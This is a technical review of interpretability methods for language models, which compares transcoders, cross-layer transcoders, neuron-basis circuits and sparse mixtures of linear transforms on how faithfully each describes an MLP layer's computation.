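The new transcoder is wrong when exactly two of the three inputs are on, but this may be rare. If each input is otherwise on one time in twenty, exactly two are on in about 0.7% of the data, while p makes up 5%. In Olah's experiments, the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty determined whether datapoint features formed.

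Language models memorise some texts, so a faithful transcoder should contain datapoint features. The transcoder's features alone therefore can't show whether the model has memorised something or only the transcoder has.

### Matching the Jacobian

At p, the transcoder and the original layer have the same output but respond differently to small changes. A small increase in x₁ raises only y₁ in the original, but it raises all three outputs in the transcoder because only the datapoint feature is active there. For these three inputs and outputs, the original's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the transcoder's is all 1s.

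Olah therefore added a penalty to the training objective:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices, which is 6 in the example. Computing it in full would take a lot of compute for a real model. It can be estimated with less compute by picking a random direction v and comparing J_MLP v with J_transcoder v, since the average squared difference over many directions is proportional to the penalty. Training with this penalty removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the three inputs involved still pointed in slightly wrong directions.

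Comparing Jacobians is more useful than comparing weights because layers with different weights can compute the same function. For instance, doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights leaves both the layer's output and its Jacobian unchanged. Jacobians measured over many inputs also show which neurons are active together.

Jacobian matching has a loophole if the sparsity penalty depends on total activation. A feature such as ReLU(10x − 9.9) has an activation of only 0.1 at x = 1, but its slope there is 10. The transcoder can use such features to adjust its Jacobian while barely increasing the penalty. Olah found that a penalty closer to a count of active features helped considerably.

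A perfect match may also be the wrong goal if the MLP computes in superposition. Suppose ten neurons represent one feature, and each also helps represent other features. When the feature is on, all ten neurons are active, so the layer also responds to small changes along the other features' directions. Olah expects the Jacobian to show one strong response, for the feature itself, and nine weak ones caused by the sharing. A transcoder that reproduced all ten responses would be modelling the interference as well as the mechanism.

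We therefore don't know how much agreement to expect from a faithful transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder and MLP Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B and found an agreement of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Superposition might account for part of the shortfall, but 0.3 is low enough to suggest that the transcoder and the MLP often respond to different changes.

### Skipping the middle step

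A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can go wrong in another way, because its features can write to later layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this with a network whose weights they set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means "exactly one of the two". Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

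e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

As with the earlier pair of ReLU neurons for "exactly one", e + f is 1 when a XOR b is true and 0 otherwise. Neurons g and h do the same for c and d. All four add up to 2 only if both XORs are true:

| a | b | c | d | Active neurons in the first layer | e + f + g + h | i |
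|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | e and h | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | e | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | None | 0 | 0 |

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It used eight features, all of which read a, b, c and d directly. Four each detected one of the four inputs that make the answer true, and wrote the correct values of the intermediate neurons and i. The other four detected false XORs and cancelled the matching intermediate values.

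This shortcut works because a single feature can detect one exact combination of input values. For example, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 for the other 15 combinations. Four such features cover every case in which the answer is true.

The CLT's account has the inputs producing i directly, so it wrongly predicts that deleting e, f, g and h before the second layer would not change i. In the actual network, deleting them would make i always 0. Transcoders trained separately for each layer found the middle step. Their first-layer features can't write to the second layer's output, so the second layer needed its own feature, which read only e, f, g and h.

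### Why extra decoders cost little

When the answer is true, the original network uses three active neurons and the CLT uses one feature. That feature needs a second decoder vector to write to the second layer, but this adds little to the usual sparsity penalty, which depends on the feature's activation multiplied by the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the concatenated vector has length √N, while separate features in each layer would have lengths that add up to N. For nine layers, the totals are 3 and 9. If training instead fixes the number of active features, extra decoder vectors are not penalized at all.

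One remedy is to add up the lengths of the decoder vectors separately, so that writing to nine layers incurs a penalty of 9. This removes the reduced penalty for writing to many layers, but it doesn't give the true circuit a lower penalty than the shortcut. A reader who tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little change in how the active features were distributed across layers. Lange and colleagues also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent long jumps but not short ones.

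The toy network's small size favors the shortcut. With n XORs instead of two, 2ⁿ inputs make the answer true, so the lookup needs 2ⁿ features, while the step-by-step network needs 2n + 1 neurons. For ten XORs, that is 1,024 features compared with 21 neurons. Lange and colleagues accept that such lookups may not be feasible in larger networks. However, a CLT with millions of features can hold many small lookups, and it only needs to cover combinations that occur in its training text.

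### Signs of skipped steps in GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs take shortcuts in language models, they should rely heavily on features in the earliest layers. Lange and colleagues found this pattern in the smallest GPT-2 model. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained under otherwise matched conditions had similar numbers in every layer. On several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B, they found that almost all of the CLT's direct contributions to the top prediction came from features in the first two layers, while those of the per-layer transcoders were spread over the whole model.

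Neither result shows that the CLT skipped a real step. CLTs are meant to replace a chain of near-identical features with one early feature, which would also move activity towards the first layers. In the Gemma comparison, the two kinds of transcoder also came from different teams and may differ in other ways. Shabalin and Piotrowski offer some independent support for the concern that CLTs skip real steps. In two other CLTs, they found that the features that wrote most strongly to later layers tended to be the least similar to any of the model's neurons, though they call this result preliminary.

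A case study illustrates what a CLT might miss. The MIT License, a common software licence, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. Using per-layer transcoders, the researchers attributed this prediction to two groups of features, one favouring words about selling and the other favouring present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The present-tense features also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Pushing their activations below zero changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in a licence the researchers made up.

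The CLT had no counterpart to the verb features. Its graph connected the prediction mostly to features in the first two layers, as if the model had memorised the text. The steering results make it likely that the model uses a general pattern for lists of verbs, but they don't prove that this pattern produces "sell" in the licence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model may look up the memorised word, in which case the CLT would be right and the per-layer transcoders would have added a step that the model doesn't take.

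One reader of an early write-up argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing values other than 1 and −1. Lange replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, since two programs could multiply any two numbers correctly by different methods. The four lookup features described above match the original network on all 16 training inputs but fail the reader's test. At a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, neuron e alone reaches 2, so the original network outputs i = 1, while all four lookup features output 0.

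Another reader asked whether the missing step matters when a single wide layer can compute the whole function. Lange answered that a CLT is meant to show how the model solved the task, and this model used two steps. The same reader thought the licence example might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. The reply was that the training objective encourages CLTs to miss features of this kind. The toy network supports that claim, but a single example from Gemma can't show how often it happens.

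### A language model with known neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a test case between toy networks and ordinary language models. The model has five layers, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, and was trained on short children's stories. After the ReLU, each MLP layer keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Its output is therefore a sum of eight known write directions, the kind of structure transcoders and SAEs are meant to find. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Given a description of a neuron, a language model was 87% accurate at identifying which texts activated it, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss.

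Korznikov and colleagues then trained a transcoder and an SAE to reproduce the output of the third layer. Each had 8,192 features, with eight active at a time. For every true write direction, they found the most similar learned one:

| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.01 | 0.038 |
| Average cosine with the true write direction | 0.709 | 0.465 |

The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower, and its average cosine was 53% higher. It also did better when both tools had four or 16 active features, and under two other ways of enforcing sparsity. The SAE did worse even though its task looks easier, since it receives the vector it has to reproduce. Having to predict the output seems to rule out some convenient but wrong features.

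The transcoder still recovered the neurons only in part. A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, and the transcoder's read directions matched less well, with an average cosine of 0.564. The closest of 8,192 random directions in this model's 256-dimensional stream would have a cosine of about 0.24. So a transcoder can reproduce 99% of a layer's output without accurately finding most of the layer's neurons, even with the same number of features and the same sparsity as the layer. But the average gives rare neurons as much weight as common ones, so the match may be better for the neurons that matter most.

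Ordinary MLPs are probably harder to recover because their features share neurons. Korznikov and colleagues produced such sharing by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the dense layer's response to a typical sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what a typical dense neuron represented. Olah expects this kind of sharing to blur the Jacobian. A more demanding test would be to train a transcoder on the dense layer and check whether it finds the original sparse neurons.

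Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model, so researchers can instead make the same change to activations in the model and in its replacement, then compare the effects. The Anthropic team that introduced CLTs did this with the replacement's errors corrected and its attention frozen. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over later layers. Some of it may come from freezing the rescaling of the stream rather than from the features. Either way, a CLT's account is more reliable for effects in nearby layers than for long chains of effects.

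### Bounds that cover a whole region

Tests like these cover only the inputs that researchers try. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for a guarantee that covers every rewording of a sentence. They treat a transcoder as faithful if, for every activation vector x in a region H, each coordinate of its output is within a small distance δ of the MLP's:

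|MLP(x) − TC(x)| ≤ δ

To construct H, they ran many rewordings of a sentence through the model and recorded the lowest and highest value of each coordinate at a chosen word. H is the box containing every vector within these limits. Their method computes an upper bound δ on the error, which they proved holds at every point in the box. They also searched for points with large errors. The true worst-case error lies between the largest error they found and δ.

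They found a substantial gap in every layer of GPT-2, for both transcoders and SAEs, and the gap grew with depth. They think the later layers' features may be too unfaithful to interpret. But δ is an absolute distance, so part of the increase may come from larger activations in later layers.

The conclusion also depends on the box, which contains much more than real rewordings. If two versions of a sentence produce the activations (0, 1) and (1, 0), the box also includes (0, 0) and (1, 1), which neither version produces. With hundreds of coordinates, most of the box may consist of combinations that no sentence would produce. This problem affects the paper's main example, a request to "culture a sample", for which an SAE on Gemma 2 2B had four biological features among its top eight. An optimiser found a point within the range of small rewordings, such as "somebody" for "someone", where all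 four disappeared from the top eight, but Ladner and Althoff don't show that any actual rewording removes them.

Ladner and Althoff also assume that features should stay the same when the meaning does. For transcoders on four models, they compared the top 20 features before and after an attack. The overlap (shared features divided by all features in either list) averaged 0.57 to 0.79 for one-word changes and 0.31 to 0.54 for full rewordings. But GPT-2's predicted next word also changed for 21% of the one-word changes. A faithful transcoder should show different features when the model's computation changes, so low overlap alone is not a sign of unfaithfulness, as they partly acknowledge.

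Even a δ of zero would not show that the mechanisms are the same. The absolute value layer computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a transcoder with a linear path could compute 2 ReLU(x) − x instead. The outputs match for every x, but only the first has a neuron that fires on negative inputs. A bound over a region is still a stricter test than agreement on the training data. It would expose Olah's datapoint feature, for example, if the region included inputs where only two of the three values are on.

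Ladner and Althoff also retrained an SAE on GPT-2's layer 6 to keep its error small throughout the box. This lowered the guaranteed bound by about 90%, and the SAE used fewer features on ordinary inputs. But only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. The experiment covered only SAEs, so it doesn't show that the same training would make a transcoder follow an MLP's computation more closely.

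### When the description is too complicated

Olah treats simplicity and faithfulness as distinct concerns. A transcoder may approximate a smooth structure with many separate features, which makes the model harder to understand but does not necessarily misrepresent it.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) describes such a structure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To break lines in fixed-width text, the model tracks how many characters the current line contains. It represents this count along a curve in a low-dimensional space, and families of sparse features divide the curve into pieces. A researcher who reads an accurate list of these features one at a time may still not notice that they form a single curve.

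It can be hard to tell a complicated description from a wrong one, as with the lookup features for final digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku's CLT. A complete table would need 55 of these features, one for each unordered pair of digits, while eight gated neurons can add any two angles on a circle. The lookup features describe Haiku's method if its neurons respond to particular pairs of digits, but if Haiku adds on circles, as Llama-3.1-8B appears to, the features produce the right digits by a different method. The attribution graph could look the same either way, so finding out which method Haiku uses requires examining its own neurons.

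## Neurons and learned features compared

Explaining a model through its own neurons avoids the question of whether a transcoder faithfully represents the model's computation, because the model computes with those neurons. Researchers turned away from neurons because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff still described neurons as densely entangled, and SAEs and transcoders as the dominant remedy.

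This view rests partly on attempts to explain neurons automatically. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7%, captured more than half the variance in a neuron's activation.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata disputes the original evidence. He helped find the car circuit in InceptionV1, where the car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons in the next layer. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, so it was not a hidden car feature. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He acknowledges that this figure depends on the minimum activation counted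 and on what counts as one job.

A neuron that serves several functions can still help explain a particular prediction if we can tell which function it is serving. Most of the 2026 evidence therefore bears on the stronger claim that neurons are useless as units of analysis.

### A grammar circuit made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". Some sentences put other nouns between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

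To test a proposed circuit, the researchers set every neuron outside it to its average activation. They then measured m, the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. Two ratios summarise the result:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons)

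"With no neurons" means that every neuron is set to its average. Attention layers keep running. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness is better. Suppose m is 5 in the full model and 1 with no neurons. If m is 4.6 with the circuit alone and 1.4 in the model without the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

Both ratios are necessary because a model may have two groups of neurons that can each do the task alone. Either group then has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also close to 1 because the model can still do the task with the other group.

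Earlier comparisons often treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its neurons. Those coordinates belong to the residual stream, where individual axes have little meaning. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the layer, just before the matrix that writes to the stream, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. This change removed most of the advantage of SAE features, and a better method of choosing neurons removed the rest.

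### Assigning credit with RelP

Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take too long, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect from gradients. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on a contrasting sentence to its value on the original one, and averages the gradient along the way. This took ten backward passes in this study. The estimates can be noisy in deep networks.

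RelP, short for relevance patching, takes one backward pass. Its score for a neuron with activation v is

(v on the original sentence − v on the contrasting one) × ∂m/∂v

where the gradient comes from a version of the model with the nonlinear parts made linear. This version gives the same outputs as the original. As in attribution graphs for transcoders, the gradient calculation treats attention and normalisation as fixed. RelP does the same with the factor 1/(1 + e^(−g)) inside SiLU.

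A gated neuron is still a product after this step, so RelP also halves the gradient through each factor. For example, a neuron with a gate value of 4 and an up value of 3 has an activation of 11.78. The activation is proportional to each factor, so without the halving, the gate and the up value would each get credit for the full 11.78. With the halving, each gets 5.89, and the credit adds up to the activation.

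Splitting the credit equally between a product's two factors is a convention. Removing either factor removes the whole product, so no split is uniquely right. RelP's scores therefore only serve to pick neurons, and Arora and colleagues tested those neurons by ablating them in the unmodified model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, making the neuron circuits about as sparse as the SAE circuits. That total comes from counting the same neuron at two tokens as two units, and Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons. Results from Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters gave further support. The neuron circuits stayed small even when the researchers chose neurons without contrasting sentences, which matters because most text has no natural contrast.

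The connections were less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness. A list of 200 neurons therefore identifies where the model handles agreement, but tracing how those neurons combine their inputs takes much more work.

### From Dallas to Austin in neurons

Arora and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which other researchers had traced through transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used RelP to select 257 neurons, then picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the groups from the earlier study: Dallas, Texas, "capital", "state", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

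They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that matched the groups' labels. For example, suppressing the Texas group produced the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group did not change the answer.

A single neuron in layer 23, whose description was the word "is" in references to state capitals, had a surprisingly large effect. Across 50 questions about different cities, changing only this neuron's strength switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that the neuron takes part in the step from state to capital.

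The match with the transcoder graph is weaker evidence. The team knew which groups to look for, hand-picked fewer than a tenth of the selected neurons, and chose the steering factor for each group. Some labels are also imprecise. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons favours words that end in "un". The remaining 234 neurons also need explaining, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

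### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons and transcoders give similar circuits, the transcoders may have learned copies of some neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such copies in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both match those of one neuron, with cosine similarities above a cut-off, usually 0.6 or 0.7. Because the neurons are gated, they use the effective read direction for each sign of the activation.

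Neuron features made up a small part of most transcoders but fired more than ten times as often as other features on average. The table gives their share for six of the models:

| Model | Share of features, two thirds of the way up | Share of activations there | Share of activations in the upper half, stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6% | 58% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 64% | 53% |
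| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 83% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 5% | 47% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 12% | 58% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 65% | 34% |

The first two columns of percentages use a cut-off of 0.6 at a single layer, and the last uses 0.7 and averages over half of the model. By the stricter count, neuron features accounted for more than half of the late activations in seven of the 13 transcoders. "About half" is a fair summary, but the share varies a lot between transcoders.

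These matches are far too close to be accidental, because in Gemma 3 4B the best match between a random direction and any neuron would have a cosine below 0.1. A match with a cosine of 0.7 is still not exact, since about half of the vector's squared length lies in other directions.

The activations match better than one would expect from the weights. A neuron's activation alone predicts well when its neuron feature fires, with a median AUC of at least 0.977 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the feature fired only about a third as often as the neuron ranked among the layer's 32 most active. A typical neuron feature therefore fires only when the neuron responds most clearly.

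Two mechanisms described earlier also appear as neuron features. In Llama 3.1 8B, transcoders had copies of the 28 addition neurons, and removing the copies' contributions lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of eight features that track position in a line followed the response of a single neuron, and most also matched its weights.

### What survives retraining

A feature that reflects the model should appear again if researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random starting point. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in the random seed. They counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder had one with similar read and write directions, with both cosines above 0.7:

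| Features in the transcoder | Stable features | Stable features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of stable features. The final count was close to 20,480, which is the number of neurons in the layer, counting each neuron once for each sign.

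These transcoders used TopK, and a different training procedure, with JumpReLU, gave a different result. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, about 67,000 were stable and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four fifths of the stable features weren't neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what these other features are. Their abstract's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP is therefore too broad, especially since many of the public transcoders they studied use JumpReLU.

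In a TopK transcoder, neuron features also changed more during training than other features did. By the end, their read directions were almost perpendicular to their random starting directions. The other features' read directions still had a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting directions, so many of these features partly reflect their initialisation. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most features still in use had turned far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

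In one experiment, researchers started a transcoder's read directions at neuron directions instead of random ones. After training, 92% of the features had a read direction with a cosine above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% from a random start, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. This is good evidence that very different dictionaries can fit a layer about equally well, so we can't choose between them by fit alone. It might also mean that neurons are the better dictionary and ordinary training fails to find them, but the features might have stayed near neurons only because training barely moves them from wherever they start.

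### Matching small changes and matching predictions

The Jacobian gives a more direct comparison with the MLP. In Gemma 3 4B, the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, and almost all of it came from neuron features. In layer 22, the neuron features alone matched the MLP's Jacobian as well as the whole transcoder did, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Other Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern in late layers, apart from the last few.

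Some of this follows from the definition, since the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron and a feature that copies a neuron also copies its term. The remaining features add little, which is more informative. A feature that combined several neurons correctly should also reproduce part of the sum, but most of the non-neuron features seem not to.

This test covers only small changes, and interference in the MLP's own Jacobian may lower the match, as Olah expects. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether features outside the neuron group respond correctly to large interventions, such as removing an input. Their results cast doubt on whether such features describe the layer's local behaviour, but don't show that the model lacks the concepts these features detect.

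Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer, with limits such as 32 or 64, and compared this pruned model with transcoders by the share of the layer output's variance left unexplained and by KL divergence. KL divergence measures how far the next-token probabilities move from the original model's and is 0 when they are identical.

Without any adjustment, the pruned neurons did badly on both. In Gemma 3 4B, their output was worse than always giving the average output would be. The researchers then trained a linear map to correct the pruned output y:

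ŷ = W y + b

With this correction, the pruned neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders across several models but still left more of the variance unexplained. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on predictions.

The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because the linear map was trained partly on KL divergence itself, while the transcoders were used as released. A linear map can't compute a new conjunction, so the nonlinear computation still comes from the few neurons kept. But the transcoders might also have improved with a similar linear map. On the replacement score for attribution graphs, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders beat pruned neurons at practical levels of sparsity, though TopK transcoders did not.

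### Word pairs that neurons miss

Transcoders have a clear advantage in detecting pairs of words such as "social security" and "public health". Each pair is a conjunction of two words, so detecting it is a direct test of whether a unit represents a new feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common pairs and, for each one, texts that contained the pair and texts with only one of its words in the relevant position. They picked the single unit in the first six layers that best separated the two kinds of text.

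For Gemma 3 4B, the text that most activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0.0% for neurons. Yet a classifier that used eight neurons from one layer separated the texts almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. The pair is therefore easy to read from a group of neurons, even though each one responds most strongly to something else. This is expected if conjunctions share neurons, but being able to read the pair from neurons doesn't by itself show that the model uses it as a feature.

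The result for transcoders also depended on how they were trained. In Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder found the right pair in 2.6% of cases. A variant that also trains smaller portions of the dictionary to work on their own found it in 21.7%, compared with 0.6% for neurons.

The result was reversed for broader concepts. On 113 classification tasks covering subjects such as sentiment, toxicity and programming languages, the best single neuron matched or beat the best transcoder feature on average in all eight models tested. In Gemma 3 4B, the average AUC was 0.854 for neurons and 0.832 for transcoder features. The difference is small, and Ye and colleagues had found transcoders slightly ahead on another set of tasks.

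The word pairs came from early layers, where neuron features are also less important to attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in all but one of the transcoders tested. In early layers they never made up more than a third, and their share fell further when the researchers kept only the most influential nodes. This may be because early neurons are more polysemantic, so copying them whole is less useful in a sparse dictionary.

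The balance between neurons and learned features may depend on the model's architecture. A mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts, in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B, the best single neuron in the experts matched the word pair in 20.1% of cases. Having many more neurons may allow more pairs to have a dedicated neuron.

### Strong and weak activations

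A neuron looks more polysemantic when its weaker activations are examined along with its strongest ones. In one of Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests, a language model was given ten texts for each of two units and had to identify which unit another text belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came only from the strongest activations, but their results became noticeably worse when the texts came from the whole range.

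A transcoder can help separate such mixed responses. When Gemma 3 4B was asked to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 activated. The transcoder had features for red that combined two to four neurons. A neuron's responses formed a distinct cluster on the texts where one of these features was also active. In this one case, the transcoder recovered a plausible concept that no single neuron isolated.

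Weak activations may have little effect on a model's output. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its chosen experts to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what activates each neuron and what its output affects. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though some were truly polysemantic.

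*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9% in each. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number grew from about 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining everything a large model does on one token would therefore involve far more neurons than the 200 that explain its choice between "is" and "are".

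Some neurons seem polysemantic only because we look at what activates them and not at what they add to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the prediction, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This leaves open whether the same neuron adds different concepts on different occasions.

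### Groups of neurons that recur

A feature spread over several neurons could still be easy to study if the same neurons acted together on many texts. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups in Llama 3.1 8B without choosing the tasks in advance. On each of about 10 million prompts, they used gradients to pick the five most influential neurons in each layer. They linked neurons that were picked together more often than chance would predict, then divided the resulting graph into groups they call communities.

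They tested each community on new prompts by setting neurons to zero in some or all of the layers it spans. A community passed if three things held:

- Removing the community changed the prediction substantially.
- Removing almost all the neurons in those layers also changed it substantially.
- Keeping the community and removing nearly everything else in those layers changed it little.

The second test matters because a community could automatically pass the third in layers that the prediction didn't need. In every test, the researchers kept a few neurons that are influential on more than a fifth of prompts.

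One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel sound after "an". Removing the six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six plus four of the generally active neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers, gave a median of 0.053.

The six neurons largely duplicate each other, so removing any one of them from the community made almost no difference. The neuron in layer 14 could produce most of the community's effect alone, and with one neuron from layer 5 it did nearly as well as all six. But two other members could replace it when it was missing. Removing neurons one at a time would therefore have suggested that none of them mattered. Another community, which copies names from earlier in the text, was much more fragile. Removing a single neuron from it raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

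Communities of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least 12 layers on 3.3%. In a smaller run, the real communities gave about 10% coverage, but shuffling neurons between them still gave about 3%, so not all of the coverage reflects real groups. Of the communities that a language model classified, 42% were for common phrases and only 4% were for retrieval and computation.

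Small groups of neurons could explain more of the model than the low coverage suggests. The search considered only the last token of each prompt, and each division of the network placed a neuron in just one community, which would break up groups that share neurons. The search also favours frequent behaviours. The theory of superposition suggests that sharing is most common among rare conjunctions, and if so, the method is most likely to miss those cases.

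### Choosing a basis

Neurons are a better starting point than learned features for explaining a particular prediction, especially in later layers and when their activations are strong. They need no extra training and leave no error term, and a researcher can ablate them directly in the model. Their main drawback is that the researcher has to find which neurons work together.

Neurons are also useful for some practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they are not the best choice when detection is the only goal.

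Transcoders are more useful for finding narrow concepts, such as word pairs, and for separating the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. When a transcoder feature matches a neuron, a researcher can test the neuron directly. When it doesn't, the feature is better treated as a hypothesis about what several neurons represent together. That hypothesis deserves more weight if the feature reappears when the transcoder is retrained.

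For example, a transcoder can supply a candidate feature for a word pair, and RelP can identify the neurons that later parts of the model rely on when the pair occurs. Ablating those neurons together, on texts with the pair and on texts with only one of its words, would test whether the model uses the conjunction or the transcoder has only made it easy to read.

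## Splitting the layer into linear maps or weight components

Neurons and transcoder features each write one fixed vector, so describing a layer with them can turn a rule that treats many inputs alike into a long list of special cases, such as the lookup features for pairs of digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder. One alternative approximates the MLP with many matrices, only a few of which are active on any input. Another tries to split the model's own weights into parts.

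### One matrix for many inputs

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace an MLP layer with what they call a MOLT:

MOLT(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

Each term is a transform. The matrix V_t reads several directions from the stream vector x, and U_t writes the result. The first factor is a gate, where φ is an activation function and b_t is a threshold. A sparsity penalty keeps most gates at zero. The rank of a transform is the number of independent directions it reads. A rank-one transform is φ(e · x − b)(v · x)u, a gated neuron with a threshold. In general, a transform is like a gated neuron with one gate but many up and write directions.

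Addition shows why this can save units. Suppose the last digit of a number sits on a circle, with 36 degrees between neighbouring digits. Adding a number that ends in 9 moves the first number's digit nine steps forward, or equivalently one step back. A transform whose gate opens when the second number ends in 9 can do this for every first number by rotating the circle by −36 degrees:

| First number ends in | Angle before | Angle after | Sum ends in |
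|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72° | 36° | 1 |
| 6 | 216° | 180° | 5 |
| 7 | 252° | 216° | 6 |

The circle lies in a plane, so the rotation needs only rank two. Ten such transforms cover every pair of digits, while a transcoder needs 55 lookup features. For the last two digits, the numbers are 100 transforms and 5,050 features.

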